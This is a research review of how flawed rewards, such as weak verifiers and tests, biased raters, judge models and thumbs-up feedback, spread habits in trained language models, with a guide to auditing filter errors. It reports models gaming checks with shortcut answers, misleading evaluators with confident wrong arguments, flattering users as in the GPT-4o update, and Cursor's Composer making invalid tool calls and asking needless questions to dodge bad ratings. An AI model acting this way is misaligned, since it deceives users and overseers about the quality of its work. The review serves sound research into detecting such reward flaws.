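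To detect this shortcut, Helff and colleagues rename the trains and cars and check the same answer again. A real rule still works, but a list of names fails. They counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed the first check and failed the second:

| Model | Shortcuts in 1,000 puzzles | Shortcuts in the hardest 250 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 32 | 18 |
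| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 83 | 59 |
| GPT-5 nano | 368 | 184 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0 | 0 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 13 | 7 |

Shortcuts were more common on hard puzzles, where honest answers fail more often and a list has the greatest advantage. Helff and colleagues found no shortcuts in models trained without verifiable rewards, such as GPT-4o. This doesn't establish that verifiable rewards cause shortcuts, because the models differ in many other ways and OpenAI has not published how it trained its own. Comparing OLMo-3.1 with OLMo-3 is more informative, because OLMo-3.1 had more reinforcement learning but otherwise the same setup. However, that comparison rests on only 13 shortcuts.

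A training experiment gives stronger evidence. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model on the puzzles for about 500 steps, one with the original, weaker verifier and one with the strict verifier that renames the trains. In the run with the weak verifier, the model's scores under both verifiers rose together until about step 250. Its score under the weak verifier then kept rising while its score under the strict one leveled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points on a 10-point scale. In the run with the strict verifier, the gap stayed near zero. They ran each setup only once, but the model could not modify the verifier in either run, so a shortcut can spread without write access.

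### Weak tests on real repositories

Zhang and colleagues studied the effect of weak tests using a larger model and more realistic tasks. They trained Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO on 512 SWE-Gym tasks, then added 493 tests to 143 of the tasks and repeated the training. The new tests caught about a quarter of the false positives in a sample of patches.

Training reward was about 13 points lower on the tasks with new tests, almost entirely because the grading was stricter. When Zhang and colleagues used the new tests to regrade patches from models trained on the old ones, the reward for those patches fell by about the same amount. In the two pairs of runs they could compare, training on the new tests instead of the old ones raised the pass rate on the new tests by only 0.4 and 1.8 points.

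False positives under the old tests also stayed roughly constant. Throughout training, the new tests would have rejected about 19% of the patches that passed the old ones on these tasks. This matches the MBPP result and fits the idea that scattered errors neither spread nor disappear. The evidence is limited because training lasted 80 steps and each task came up only two or three times. Scores on held-out benchmarks did not change detectably either, but their tests also accept wrong patches, so they could have missed an improvement.

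Tests that rejected correct fixes may have done more harm. Zhang and colleagues found such tests in 55% of the 2,001 tasks they judged. Models trained on a set without these tasks scored 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on two held-out benchmarks than models trained on an equally large set of original tasks. The cleaned set also contained more hard tasks that the model could solve, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

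These rejections can themselves favor a habit when true-positive rates are uneven, meaning that correct answers with the habit pass more often than other correct answers. One task asked for a warning about an outdated input format without specifying the wording, but the hidden test required the exact sentence from the original project. In one group of eight answers, every patch added a warning. The two that reproduced the project's sentence passed, and four others failed only because they worded it differently, so the reward favored recalling the original text over fixing the problem.

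## Raters who favor confident or flattering answers

A test suite runs a program, but a rater usually judges an answer by reading it. Checking a factual claim can take minutes, while tone is obvious at once. Raters who lack the time or knowledge to check rely on tone, polish and whether the answer matches what they already believe. If two wrong answers differ only in tone, a hurried rater is more likely to accept the confident one, which makes the rater's error habit-correlated.

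Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had crowdworkers check language model answers for ten types of error and had a separate group rate the same answers from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most, and factual errors lowered it much less. The crowdworkers checking for errors agreed with each other least about factual errors. Their agreement was 0.64 for factual errors and 0.94 for refusals, where 1 is perfect agreement.

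The researchers also mixed in answers that a model had written for a different prompt. The mismatch made these answers irrelevant but did not make their claims any less true. Crowdworkers still marked them as having more factual errors, probably because a bad overall impression affected how they judged everything else.

### Assertive wording and missed errors

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues varied the tone. They told models to answer either cautiously or authoritatively, hid this instruction from the crowdworkers, and checked a sample of the answers themselves. The table shows how often each group found a factual error:

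| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers | Errors that crowdworkers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% | at least 43% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | at least 79% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% | at least 91% |

The last column is based on the assumptions that every error the crowdworkers marked was real and that the sample was typical. Assertive answers had about twice as many errors as cautious ones, but crowdworkers found fewer than a third as many errors in the assertive answers as in the cautious ones.

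If a developer kept every answer in which the crowdworkers found no factual error, it would keep 97.8% of assertive answers and 92.9% of cautious ones, a ratio of 1.05, so assertiveness would spread slowly. Under the researchers' labels, the ratio would be 0.86 and assertiveness should decline, so the raters' bias is large enough to reverse the direction of selection.

Part of the difference in true error rates probably comes from length, since cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers' own labels may also be somewhat biased. Hosking and colleagues also looked for an effect on training and found that Llama 2 13B, which was trained on a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than other models with the same quality rating. This is weak evidence, because the models differed in many other ways.

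### People misled after preference training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of training directly in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one task, a model answered a two-choice question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and students had ten minutes to judge it and could run their own tests.

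Wen and colleagues then trained the models with reinforcement learning. For the questions, they used a reward model trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and, separately, another trained on votes from ChatbotArena, a site where users compare answers from two models. For the programming tasks, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest unit tests, to imitate the students, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot.

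| Task and source of the reward | Change in human approval | False-positive rate before | False-positive rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, ChatbotArena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose while true correctness barely changed. The false-positive rates cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so they did not rise because the model failed different questions. The evaluators also kept trying. They used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly more time on the trained model's programs than on the original's. More of the failures now looked the way the raters liked, as with the uneven filter in the earlier example.

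The trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent than the original model's, and evaluators found its invented evidence more convincing. The original model sometimes started by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which was easy to catch. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read but often passed every test the students wrote. In one case, a program that passed all of the student's tests passed only 26.8% of the full test suite. The original model's program failed the student's first test, though it passed 58.3% of the full suite.

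Models trained on true correctness instead were more accurate and misled people far less. Since the training method was the same, this suggests that flaws in the reward were the cause. But the experiment doesn't isolate any single habit, and it used now-old models with about 7 billion parameters.

### Hedges and stated confidence

Raters may dislike doubt more than they like certainty. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with emphatic words 0.82, and statements with hedges −1.86. On the Bradley–Terry scale, the 5.89-point gap between plain and hedged statements means the plain one is preferred more than 99% of the time. Human preference data also showed a bias against hedges and no general preference for emphasis. Such raters select for the habit of leaving out hedges, which a developer who counted only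 words like "definitely" would miss.

To separate confidence from quality, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, had reward models rate two copies of the same answer, one ending with a random confidence score from 7 to 10 and the other with a score from 0 to 3. The models consistently rated the copy with the higher score above the other, whether the answer was good or bad. When two different answers were compared, and the better one had the low score and the worse one the high score, the models rated the worse answer higher much more often than they did without the scores.

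Leng and colleagues also compared public models before and after preference training. Before training, the models' stated confidence on multiple-choice questions was spread over much of the scale, and afterward it was concentrated near the top. The bias would produce this shift, but comparing finished models can't show how much of the shift the bias caused.

In an experiment in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), hedges appeared on all 36 turns where the AI was wrong and on no others. People's acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%, with no significant change on correct turns. This is good for users, but if acceptance were the reward, an unhedged mistake would be rewarded 1.7 times as often as a hedged one, so training would remove hedges from the answers that need them most.

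Hedging also became less useful when the AI used its own uncertainty to decide where to hedge. It flagged 29 wrong turns and 13 correct ones. Acceptance fell by 16 points on the flagged wrong turns and by 18 points on correct turns overall, though neither drop was statistically significant. A model that can't tell its wrong turns from its correct ones may therefore lose approval on both by hedging. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) also reports overreliance on confident models across languages.

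Overconfidence can grow even without a biased rater. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compares several rewards for small models that state their confidence in each answer. Rewarding only correctness produced the most overconfident models, while rewards that also scored the stated confidence tended to produce better calibrated ones. One likely reason is that confident answers are right more often, so even a perfect verifier selects for confidence. The model then also sounds confident when it is wrong, and a reward for correctness alone doesn't penalize the added confidence.

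### The comparisons that teach a reward model to flatter

A rater errs toward flattery by preferring an answer that agrees with a user's mistake. In an example from Shapira and colleagues, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and guesses that it can. Some of the model's answers agree with the guess and others correct it.

If raters compare two agreeing answers, they may reveal which one is better written, but not whether agreement beats correction. The same goes for two correcting answers. Only a *mixed pair*, with one answer of each type, can create a gap between the average rewards of the two groups. Shapira and colleagues summarize these comparisons with the *mixed-pair bias statistic*. Under the Bradley–Terry model it is

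B = mean of log[P/(1 − P)] over mixed pairs

where P is the probability that raters prefer the agreeing answer. The pairs consist of answers drawn at random from each group of the original model's outputs. If raters prefer agreement 60% of the time in every pair, B is 0.41. If they are indifferent, B is zero.

Shapira and colleagues prove that B equals the difference in mean reward, r̄₁ − r̄₀, if the raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly and the reward model learns from unlimited data. If B is positive, their earlier covariance results then imply that weak optimization makes the model agree with the user's mistake more often.

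Agreeing answers can win most mixed pairs and still have a negative B. Suppose 80% of the agreeing answers are mild and beat a correction 70% of the time, while the other 20% endorse something absurd and win only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 56% of all comparisons, but

B = 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × (−4.60) = −0.24

The log odds of a near-certain loss are so large that a few such losses outweigh many narrow wins. Shapira and colleagues show that this can happen at any average win rate below 100%.

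A negative B describes only weak optimization, so agreement can still rise when optimization is stronger. In this example, a correcting answer has a reward of 0 and a mild agreeing answer has a reward of 0.85. Once the penalty β falls below about 8.6, the mild answers gain more weight than the absurd ones lose. At β = 1, agreement rises from 50% to 65% of answers, because training mostly removes the absurd flattery and keeps the mild kind.

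Real choices may not fit the Bradley–Terry model. For instance, raters might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of scores can reproduce. Shapira and colleagues then prove a weaker result:

r̄₁ − r̄₀ ≥ B − ε/(δ(1 − δ))

Here ε is the average error in the reward model's predicted probabilities on mixed pairs, and all true and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. If ε is 5 percentage points and δ is 0.1, B must exceed 0.56 for the theorem to guarantee that the reward favors agreement. That threshold corresponds to raters preferring agreement about 64% of the time in every pair. A smaller bias might have the same effect, but in one of the paper's counterexamples, B is 0.32 and the reward model slightly favors correction.

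### Why raters prefer agreement and how often rewards do

A rater may prefer agreement because it seems supportive, even when the rater doesn't share the user's belief. Shapira and colleagues cite an analysis by Sharma and colleagues (2024), in which raters tended to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after the analysis controlled for truthfulness and other qualities. A rater may also share the user's misconception, in which case the flattering answer looks correct.

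The second explanation suggests that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but do not test it. If they are right, feedback from an assistant's own users should be more biased toward agreement than feedback from independent raters, because users rate answers to prompts that contain their own mistakes.

In Shapira and colleagues' earlier test, with 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers per prompt, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged the model's first answer with "Are you sure?" The share was similar across three public reward models of different sizes (about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters).

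As described earlier, best-of-N selection changed the model's behavior on each group of prompts in the direction that the group's reward gap predicted. Correction had the higher average reward on most prompts, but flattery can still increase overall, depending on the size of the gap on each prompt and how often the model already agrees. Suppose the gap is 2 points in favor of agreement on 35% of prompts and 1 point in favor of correction on the rest, and the model initially agrees equally often on all prompts. Weak optimization then slightly increases agreement on average. Shapira and colleagues also found that a public model trained with PPO agreed with users' mistakes more often than it did before that training.

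### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that was trained partly on users' ratings. OpenAI began rolling out the update on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it on April 28. The updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

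OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its second, more specific explanation, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, was that the update had added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI said the signal was often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But the changes in the update weakened the influence of the company's primary reward signal.

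Changing how much each signal counts toward the reward can reverse the direction of selection even if no rater changes. As an invented example, suppose the primary signal scores flattering answers 0.5 points lower than honest ones on average, while user feedback scores them 1 point higher. If user feedback makes up 10% of the reward, flattering answers score 0.35 points lower overall. At 40%, they score 0.10 points higher, with the reversal at one third. Adding a useful signal can therefore remove the primary signal's safeguard against flattery.

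OpenAI's checks before the release also relied partly on impressions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the company told testers to focus on tone and style and gave them no explicit instructions about flattery. Some testers said the model seemed slightly "off," but the company launched it because users rated it well in A/B tests, in which different users receive different versions.

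The A/B tests show that users can rate a flattering assistant favorably, at least in the short term, but not that they liked the flattery itself, because the update changed other things too. The tests were also a weak safety check. If user approval is part of the reward, and users approve of flattery, then flattery will look like an improvement in any test that measures approval. The complaints that led OpenAI to withdraw the update also came from users, but they weren't ratings of single answers.

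The evidence that the thumbs signal helped cause the change is OpenAI's own diagnosis, which is plausible and fits the theory. A stronger test would be to train the same update with and without that signal and compare how often each version agrees with users' mistakes.

### How Composer avoided negative feedback

Cursor's coding model Composer also learns from its users, and Jackson and colleagues describe two habits it developed that kept bad work from receiving a bad rating.

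Composer reads files and runs commands by making tool calls. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call. On tasks where it was likely to fail, Composer learned to make an invalid call, which avoided a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

The discard rule matters only when rejected traces also train the model. In fine-tuning on accepted samples, failed and discarded traces both have zero weight. A trace with a broken call can't be accepted, so the habit of making broken calls declines.

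In reinforcement learning, a failed trace makes the model less likely to repeat what it did, while a discarded trace has no direct effect. Suppose success earns +1, failure earns −1, and training compares each reward with an average of 0 over all tasks. On a task where 20% of honest attempts succeed, an attempt earns −0.6 on average, so training makes honest attempts less likely. Discarded broken calls then become more likely, because the probabilities must add up to one. On a task where 80% succeed, the average is +0.6 and training makes broken calls rarer. The habit therefore grows only where failure is likely, as it did in Composer. If a broken call earns −1 instead of being discarded, it does worse than an honest attempt does on average on both tasks.

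GRPO compares answers to the same prompt. If it leaves discarded traces out of the comparison, the remaining advantages add up to zero, so training does not discourage honest attempts as a group. But this requires several answers to each request, and a coding assistant normally gives its user only one.

Composer's other habit was asking unnecessary questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Some questions are useful, but because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed. Without a correction, the rate of editing would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and adjusted the reward.

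Neither habit made Composer more confident or flattering. User feedback can favor whatever avoids a bad rating, which may mean hiding doubt in one product and avoiding work in another. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating harder to get away with, because they are trying to get something done and each attempted hack effectively becomes a bug report. This argument holds better for a broken tool call, which leaves the user with nothing, than for a wrong but pleasing answer, which the user may never report.

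### Judge models

Replacing human raters with a language model removes errors caused by impatience, but the ratings still depend on appearances. Gupta and Joshi find that judge models usually err by accepting answers they should reject, and some accept answers with no content. Single symbols or generic openings, such as a promise to reason step by step, raised the average false-positive rate to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 66.8% for Qwen2.5-72B, compared with 14.6% for GPT-4o.

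Models can learn to exploit these weaknesses during training. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, 94% of a model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:", which its judge tended to accept. In another, five of ten training runs on math problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers. These are extreme forms of a habit that the judge accepts as good work, and they are easy to notice because the habit has replaced the actual answers.

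Researchers trained a model against a process reward model, which scores the individual steps of an answer. When they rephrased the trained model's answers, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared. If the rephrasing kept the meaning, that part of the gain came from wording.

In one study, researchers planted eight biases in judges. The models being trained exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 training steps, and never exploited the other two. Biases less related to the task took longer to exploit.

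A judge may also favor text that resembles its own writing. This matters most when developers pool traces from several models, because the judge can then accept more traces from its own family and pass on that family's habits. If one model writes all the traces, the judge's selection can depend only on features that vary between them, such as how closely each answer follows the model's usual phrasing.

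Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that nine leading judge models provide only about as much information as two independent votes. The judge that supplies the gold label can also share the bias. Models trained against judges that reason before they answer produced outputs that also fooled the stronger judge used to check them, so the audit counted false positives as successes.

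### The same reward model and different habits

Most of the evidence so far covers either a rater's bias or a change in a trained model. Africa and Mani connect the two with a rejection-sampling test. They started with models they had trained to misbehave in one of four ways. Each model wrote several answers per prompt, and Skywork-Reward-V2, a public reward model with 8 billion parameters, picked the best one. They then fine-tuned on the selected answers. They repeated this with four models and five random seeds, for 20 runs per type of misbehavior.

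The table compares the results with a control, in which the same four models trained on a single answer per prompt without any selection. Changes are in percentage points:

| Misbehavior | Runs in which it fell | Mean change with the reward model | Mean change without selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws in a reward | 13 of 20 | −6.2 | −7.1 |
| Broad misbehavior learned from narrow training | 15 of 20 | −0.5 | −0.8 |
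| Relying on misleading cues in the data | 8 of 20 | +1.7 | +1.2 |
| Agreeing with users' mistakes | 2 of 20 | +1.5 | −0.7 |

Agreement was the only misbehavior whose average moved in opposite directions with and without selection. Exploiting flaws in a reward fell about as much in the control as with selection, so the reward model probably contributed little to that decline.

The rise in agreement is small. Agreement fell in 2 of 20 runs with the reward model and in 6 of 20 without selection, a difference that chance could explain. The control also used the model's most likely answer to each prompt instead of random samples, which could account for part of the gap. The result is consistent with reward models favoring agreement, but it is not strong evidence on its own.

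The starting model can matter more than the selection rule. Africa and Mani generated training answers with five methods. Across these methods, agreement rose by an average of 19.8 points in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B but hardly changed in the instruction-tuned version, which had already gone through preference training. Preference training can therefore sometimes keep later training from amplifying flattery, even though biased preferences are one way that flattery spreads.

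## Estimating the correlation from audited traces

A developer can measure whether a filter's errors favor a habit by getting gold labels for a few hundred traces. The sample must include traces the filter rejected, because the FPR is the share of all failed traces that the filter accepts.

### The audit step by step

The audit starts with a definition of the habit that two readers would apply the same way. "Changes a file in the test directory" works better than "cheats," which mixes the behavior with a judgment about it. A *detector*, such as a search for edited file paths or a model answering one written question, then marks whether each trace shows the habit. The developer should settle the definition and the detector before looking at the verdicts, to avoid picking whichever version shows the largest gap.

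The traces are sorted into four cells by whether the detector finds the habit and whether the filter accepts the trace. Both are easy to run on every trace, so the developer knows exactly how many traces are in each cell. Labelers then judge a random sample from each cell without seeing the filter's decisions.

Let N be the number of traces in a cell and f the share of its labeled traces that failed. The cell then contains about N × f failures and N × (1 − f) successes. With the subscripts a and r for accepted and rejected traces, the rates for traces with the habit are

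FPR₁ = N₁ₐf₁ₐ / (N₁ₐf₁ₐ + N₁ᵣf₁ᵣ)

TPR₁ = N₁ₐ(1 − f₁ₐ) / (N₁ₐ(1 − f₁ₐ) + N₁ᵣ(1 − f₁ᵣ))

The counts and labels for traces without the habit give FPR₀ and TPR₀ in the same way. Suppose a developer audits the uneven filter from the earlier example with 550 gold labels, and the samples happen to be typical of their cells:

| Cell | Traces | Labeled | Failed among labeled | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
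| Habit, accepted | 450 | 100 | 80 | 360 |
| Habit, rejected | 50 | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| No habit, accepted | 4,430 | 200 | 7 | 155 |
| No habit, rejected | 5,070 | 200 | 181 | 4,588 |

FPR₁ is 90% (360 of 400) and FPR₀ is 3.3% (155 of 4,743), a gap of about 87 points. Both TPRs are near 90%. The estimated success rates are 20% with the habit and 50% without it. The acceptance ratio of 1.93 is computed from the trace counts alone, without labels.

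Using these estimates in the three-term split gives −0.26 from selection for real success and +0.69 from uneven false positives, which matches the earlier figures. The filter's errors therefore account for the habit's growth.

Weighting by N matters because the developer chose how many traces to label in each cell. Among the labeled traces with the habit, 80 are accepted failures and 40 are rejected failures. Without the weights, the FPR would be 80/120, or 67%, instead of 90%, only because the developer labeled every trace in the small rejected cell.

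If the traces are independent, the standard error of an estimated FPR is approximately

FPR(1 − FPR) × √[(1 − fₐ)/(nₐfₐ) + (1 − fᵣ)/(nᵣfᵣ)]

where n is the number of traces labeled in a cell. In the example this gives 0.8 points for FPR₁ and 1.2 points for FPR₀, so the 95% margin of error on the gap is about 2.8 points. Nearly all the uncertainty in FPR₀ comes from the seven failures found among accepted traces without the habit. Labeling 200 more traces in that cell would cut its standard error to 0.8 points, while 200 more in the rejected cell would barely change it.

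A small pilot can show where the remaining labels should go. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) use one to correct a judge model's accuracy figures. They first collect human labels for about ten correct and ten incorrect answers, estimate the judge's two error rates, and choose the mix of further labels that narrows the final interval most. A developer auditing a habit could do the same with a pilot sample from each of the four cells.

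When raters give scores, the audit compares the scores of traces with and without the habit, among traces of equal gold quality. An average can hide a bias that appears only at some scores. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) therefore divides answers into groups associated with known biases. For each group, it compares the judge's confidence with how often people prefer the answer, separately within each band of confidence, and takes the largest error as the group's bias. In trace filtering, the top band matters most because strong optimization selects mainly from it.

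### Why accepted traces alone mislead

Auditing only accepted traces, the ones that enter the training set, measures the share of them that are wrong rather than the FPR, which is the share of wrong traces that the filter accepts. With the even filter from the earlier example, 31% of accepted traces with the habit are wrong, compared with 10% of those without it, although the FPR is 10% for both.

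Auditing only the accepted traces gives very little information about the FPR, because the FPR also depends on how many of the rejected traces failed. For example, the even filter accepts 26% of traces with the habit. If all the rejected ones had failed, the FPR would be about 10%, and if they had all succeeded, it would be 100%.

An audit of only the accepted traces can miss a real bias. Suppose traces with a habit succeed 80% of the time, other traces succeed 50% of the time, and the filter accepts 90% of the successful traces in both groups. If it also accepts 40% of failed traces with the habit and 10% of failed traces without it, then 10% of the accepted traces in each group are failures. The audit would find no difference between the groups, even though the filter is four times as likely to accept a failed trace when it has the habit.

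Medical researchers call this problem *verification bias*. Doctors usually order a biopsy only after a screening test comes back positive, so they seldom learn whether people who tested negative have the disease. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an invented example with 500 patients. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds disease in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, which finds disease in five.

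Among biopsied patients only, the scan detects 91% of disease and correctly clears 58% of healthy people. The standard correction, published by Begg and Greenes in 1983, assumes that patients who weren't biopsied resemble biopsied patients with the same scan result, and scales each group up to its full size. Under that assumption, about 67 of the 100 patients with abnormal scans and 50 of the 400 with normal scans have disease. The corrected figures are 57% of disease detected and 91% of healthy people cleared, so the scan is better at clearing healthy people than at detecting disease, the opposite of the uncorrected result. The estimator for the four cells applies the same correction separately to traces with the habit and traces without it.

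*Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that the estimated share of positive results that are correct stays unbiased if the decision to check a result depends only on the test result. The 31% and 10% figures likewise accurately describe the accepted traces, and would be wrong only as estimates of the FPR.

A prostate screening study shows the same pattern in real data. Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, analyzed 403 men who each had three screening tests, 166 of whom then had a biopsy. Correcting for verification bias raised the estimated share of healthy men cleared by MRI from 50.7% to 78.9%. The estimated share of positive MRI results that were cancer barely changed, from 15.9% to 16.4%.

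That study also had a weakness that an audit of traces should avoid. Of the 221 men with three negative results, only one had a biopsy, and doctors chose him because software had spotted a lesion. The correction uses his result to represent the other 220. Day and colleagues repeat the usual advice to check a random sample of people who test negative. For a filter, this means checking a random sample of rejected traces, not only the ones users complained about.

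Even random samples give unstable estimates when an important cell contains very few cases. In the example from Cronin and Vickers, finding one diseased patient instead of two among the 40 biopsied people with normal scans would raise the estimated detection rate from 77% to 87%. An estimate that depends on one or two traces needs more labels.

### The same problem in epidemiology

Epidemiologists have long distinguished errors that are equally common in two groups from errors that are more common in one. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* calls misclassification *non-differential* if, for example, sick people are equally likely to be misclassified whether or not they had the exposure under study, and *differential* if the probability differs between the groups. Non-differential errors make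 a real effect look smaller, with some exceptions, but differential errors can push the estimate either way.

Even small differences in error rates between groups can bias an estimate. In simulations from *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19*, a test that detected 97.5% of cases among vaccinated people and 92.5% among unvaccinated people typically raised the estimated odds ratio by 9%. Swapping the two rates lowered it by 4%.

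Habit-correlated error is differential misclassification with the habit as the exposure and true success as the outcome. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, applies the idea to automatic scorers of language models. In the notation used here, each group's acceptance rate is its true success rate plus a net error b:

A₁ − A₀ = (p₁ − p₀) + (b₁ − b₀), where b = (1 − p)FPR − p(1 − TPR)

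Crayton points out that b can differ between groups even when the error rates are equal, because the same rates apply to different proportions of successes and failures. For the even filter, b₁ is 0.06 and b₀ is zero, which shrinks the true difference of −0.30 to −0.24. In the three-term split, this shrinkage appears as weaker selection for real success rather than as a bias toward the habit.

Crayton tested a scorer on answers to questions about cities, films and scientists that do not exist. Six models answered under six kinds of prompt, some of which contained insistent claims that the subject was real. The scorer marked whether each answer contained an unsupported claim, and another language model supplied the reference labels. Over 288 answers, the scorer's F1, a common accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, was 0.916, but its false positive rate ranged from 2.6% under one prompt to 33.3%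 under another.

This spread could be due to chance, because each FPR was based on only 20 to 38 answers and a statistical test could not rule out that all six true rates were equal (p = 0.11). Stronger evidence came from 300 matched cases, in which the same model answered the same question under different follow-up prompts. Follow-ups that expressed certainty instead of asking neutrally raised unsupported claims by 9.3 points according to the scorer, but by only 2.3 points according to the reference labels. The difference between the two estimates was statistically significant.

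### How many traces to label

For a gap between two FPRs, the number of failed traces needed of each kind is approximately

n = 7.85 × [FPR₁(1 − FPR₁) + FPR₀(1 − FPR₀)] / (FPR₁ − FPR₀)²

The constant corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level. Small gaps quickly become expensive to detect:

| FPR with the habit | FPR without it | Failed traces needed of each kind |
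|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 36 |
| 30% | 20% | 290 |
| 25% | 20% | 1,090 |
| 22% | 20% | 6,500 |

Crayton gets nearly the same number, 292, for a 10-point gap in this range.

Random sampling is impractical when a habit is rare. If a habit appears in 1% of traces and 80% of those traces fail, only eight in 1,000 traces are failures with the habit, so finding 290 of them takes about 36,000 gold labels. With a habit detector, the developer still has to scan about 36,000 traces but needs to label only about 940. Labeling the roughly 360 traces with the habit yields 290 failures, and if half of the other traces fail, labeling 580 of them yields 290 failures without it. Any estimate for the whole population, such as the overall FPR, then has to weight each habit group by its real size.

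Reweighting works only if the developer records how likely each trace was to enter the sample. Crayton also collected a sample that deliberately overrepresented difficult answers. Under one prompt, 63% of the scorer's positive labels in that sample were right, compared with 97% in the balanced sample. A sample of hard cases is useful for finding failures, but its raw percentages don't describe the whole population.

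The calculation also assumes that traces are independent, but traces from the same prompt rarely are. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) examined a small Qwen model's answers to math problems, in 24,998 groups of eight answers per problem. Verifier errors within a group had a correlation of 0.53. Survey researchers account for this kind of clustering with the *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases per cluster and ρ is the correlation within clusters. Here the design effect is 4.7, so eight answers carry about as much information as 1.7 independent ones.

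At that correlation, an audit that took eight failed traces from every prompt would need about 1,370 of each kind instead of 290. Labeling one or two traces from each of many prompts takes far fewer labels. Clustering varies with the form of the answer, though. It was strong for fractions and square roots and close to zero for answers with units.

An audit large enough to detect a bias may still be too small to correct for it. Crayton used 48 labeled answers per prompt to adjust another comparison, which moved the estimated effect from 11.3 points to 3.2, with a 95% interval from −14.6 to 19.7. Labeling all the matched cases gave an estimate of 7.0 points with a much narrower interval.

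### Comparing traces from the same prompt

Hard prompts can make a filter look biased even when it treats the habit neutrally. A model may hedge or recheck its work more often on hard problems, and verifiers make different errors on those problems. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models judge answers to math, knowledge and logic problems without an answer key. The judges recognized correct answers less often on harder problems, but how well they rejected wrong answers showed no consistent trend. Gupta and Joshi cite figures showing that judges rejected 49% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest.

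Suppose a model produces 800 correct traces on easy problems and 200 on hard ones, and the verifier has these two false-negative rates. A habit appears in 10% of the correct traces on easy problems and 50% of those on hard problems. The verifier's TPR is 73% with the habit and 93% without it, so a pooled audit would show a bias of 21 points even though the habit doesn't affect the verifier's verdict on any problem.

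The FPR can mislead for a similar reason. If some coding tasks have weak tests and the habit is more common on those tasks, incorrect solutions with the habit will pass more often, even if the habit itself doesn't affect the test results.

Comparing traces from the same prompt removes these differences. The developer can select prompts where the detector found traces of both kinds, label all the traces on those prompts, and combine the results as

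FPR gap = Σ wᵢ(FPR₁ᵢ − FPR₀ᵢ) / Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = n₁ᵢn₀ᵢ/(n₁ᵢ + n₀ᵢ)

Here n₁ᵢ and n₀ᵢ are the numbers of failed traces on prompt i with and without the habit. A prompt gets zero weight if all its failed traces have the habit or none do.

Correlation within prompts makes this comparison more precise because errors shared by both traces cancel out. If Xin's correlation of 0.53 also held between one failed trace with the habit and one without it, distinguishing a 30% error rate from a 20% one would take about 140 pairs instead of 290. This is a rough estimate because Xin's figure covers all verifier errors and, as Xin says, may partly reflect differences in difficulty between prompts.

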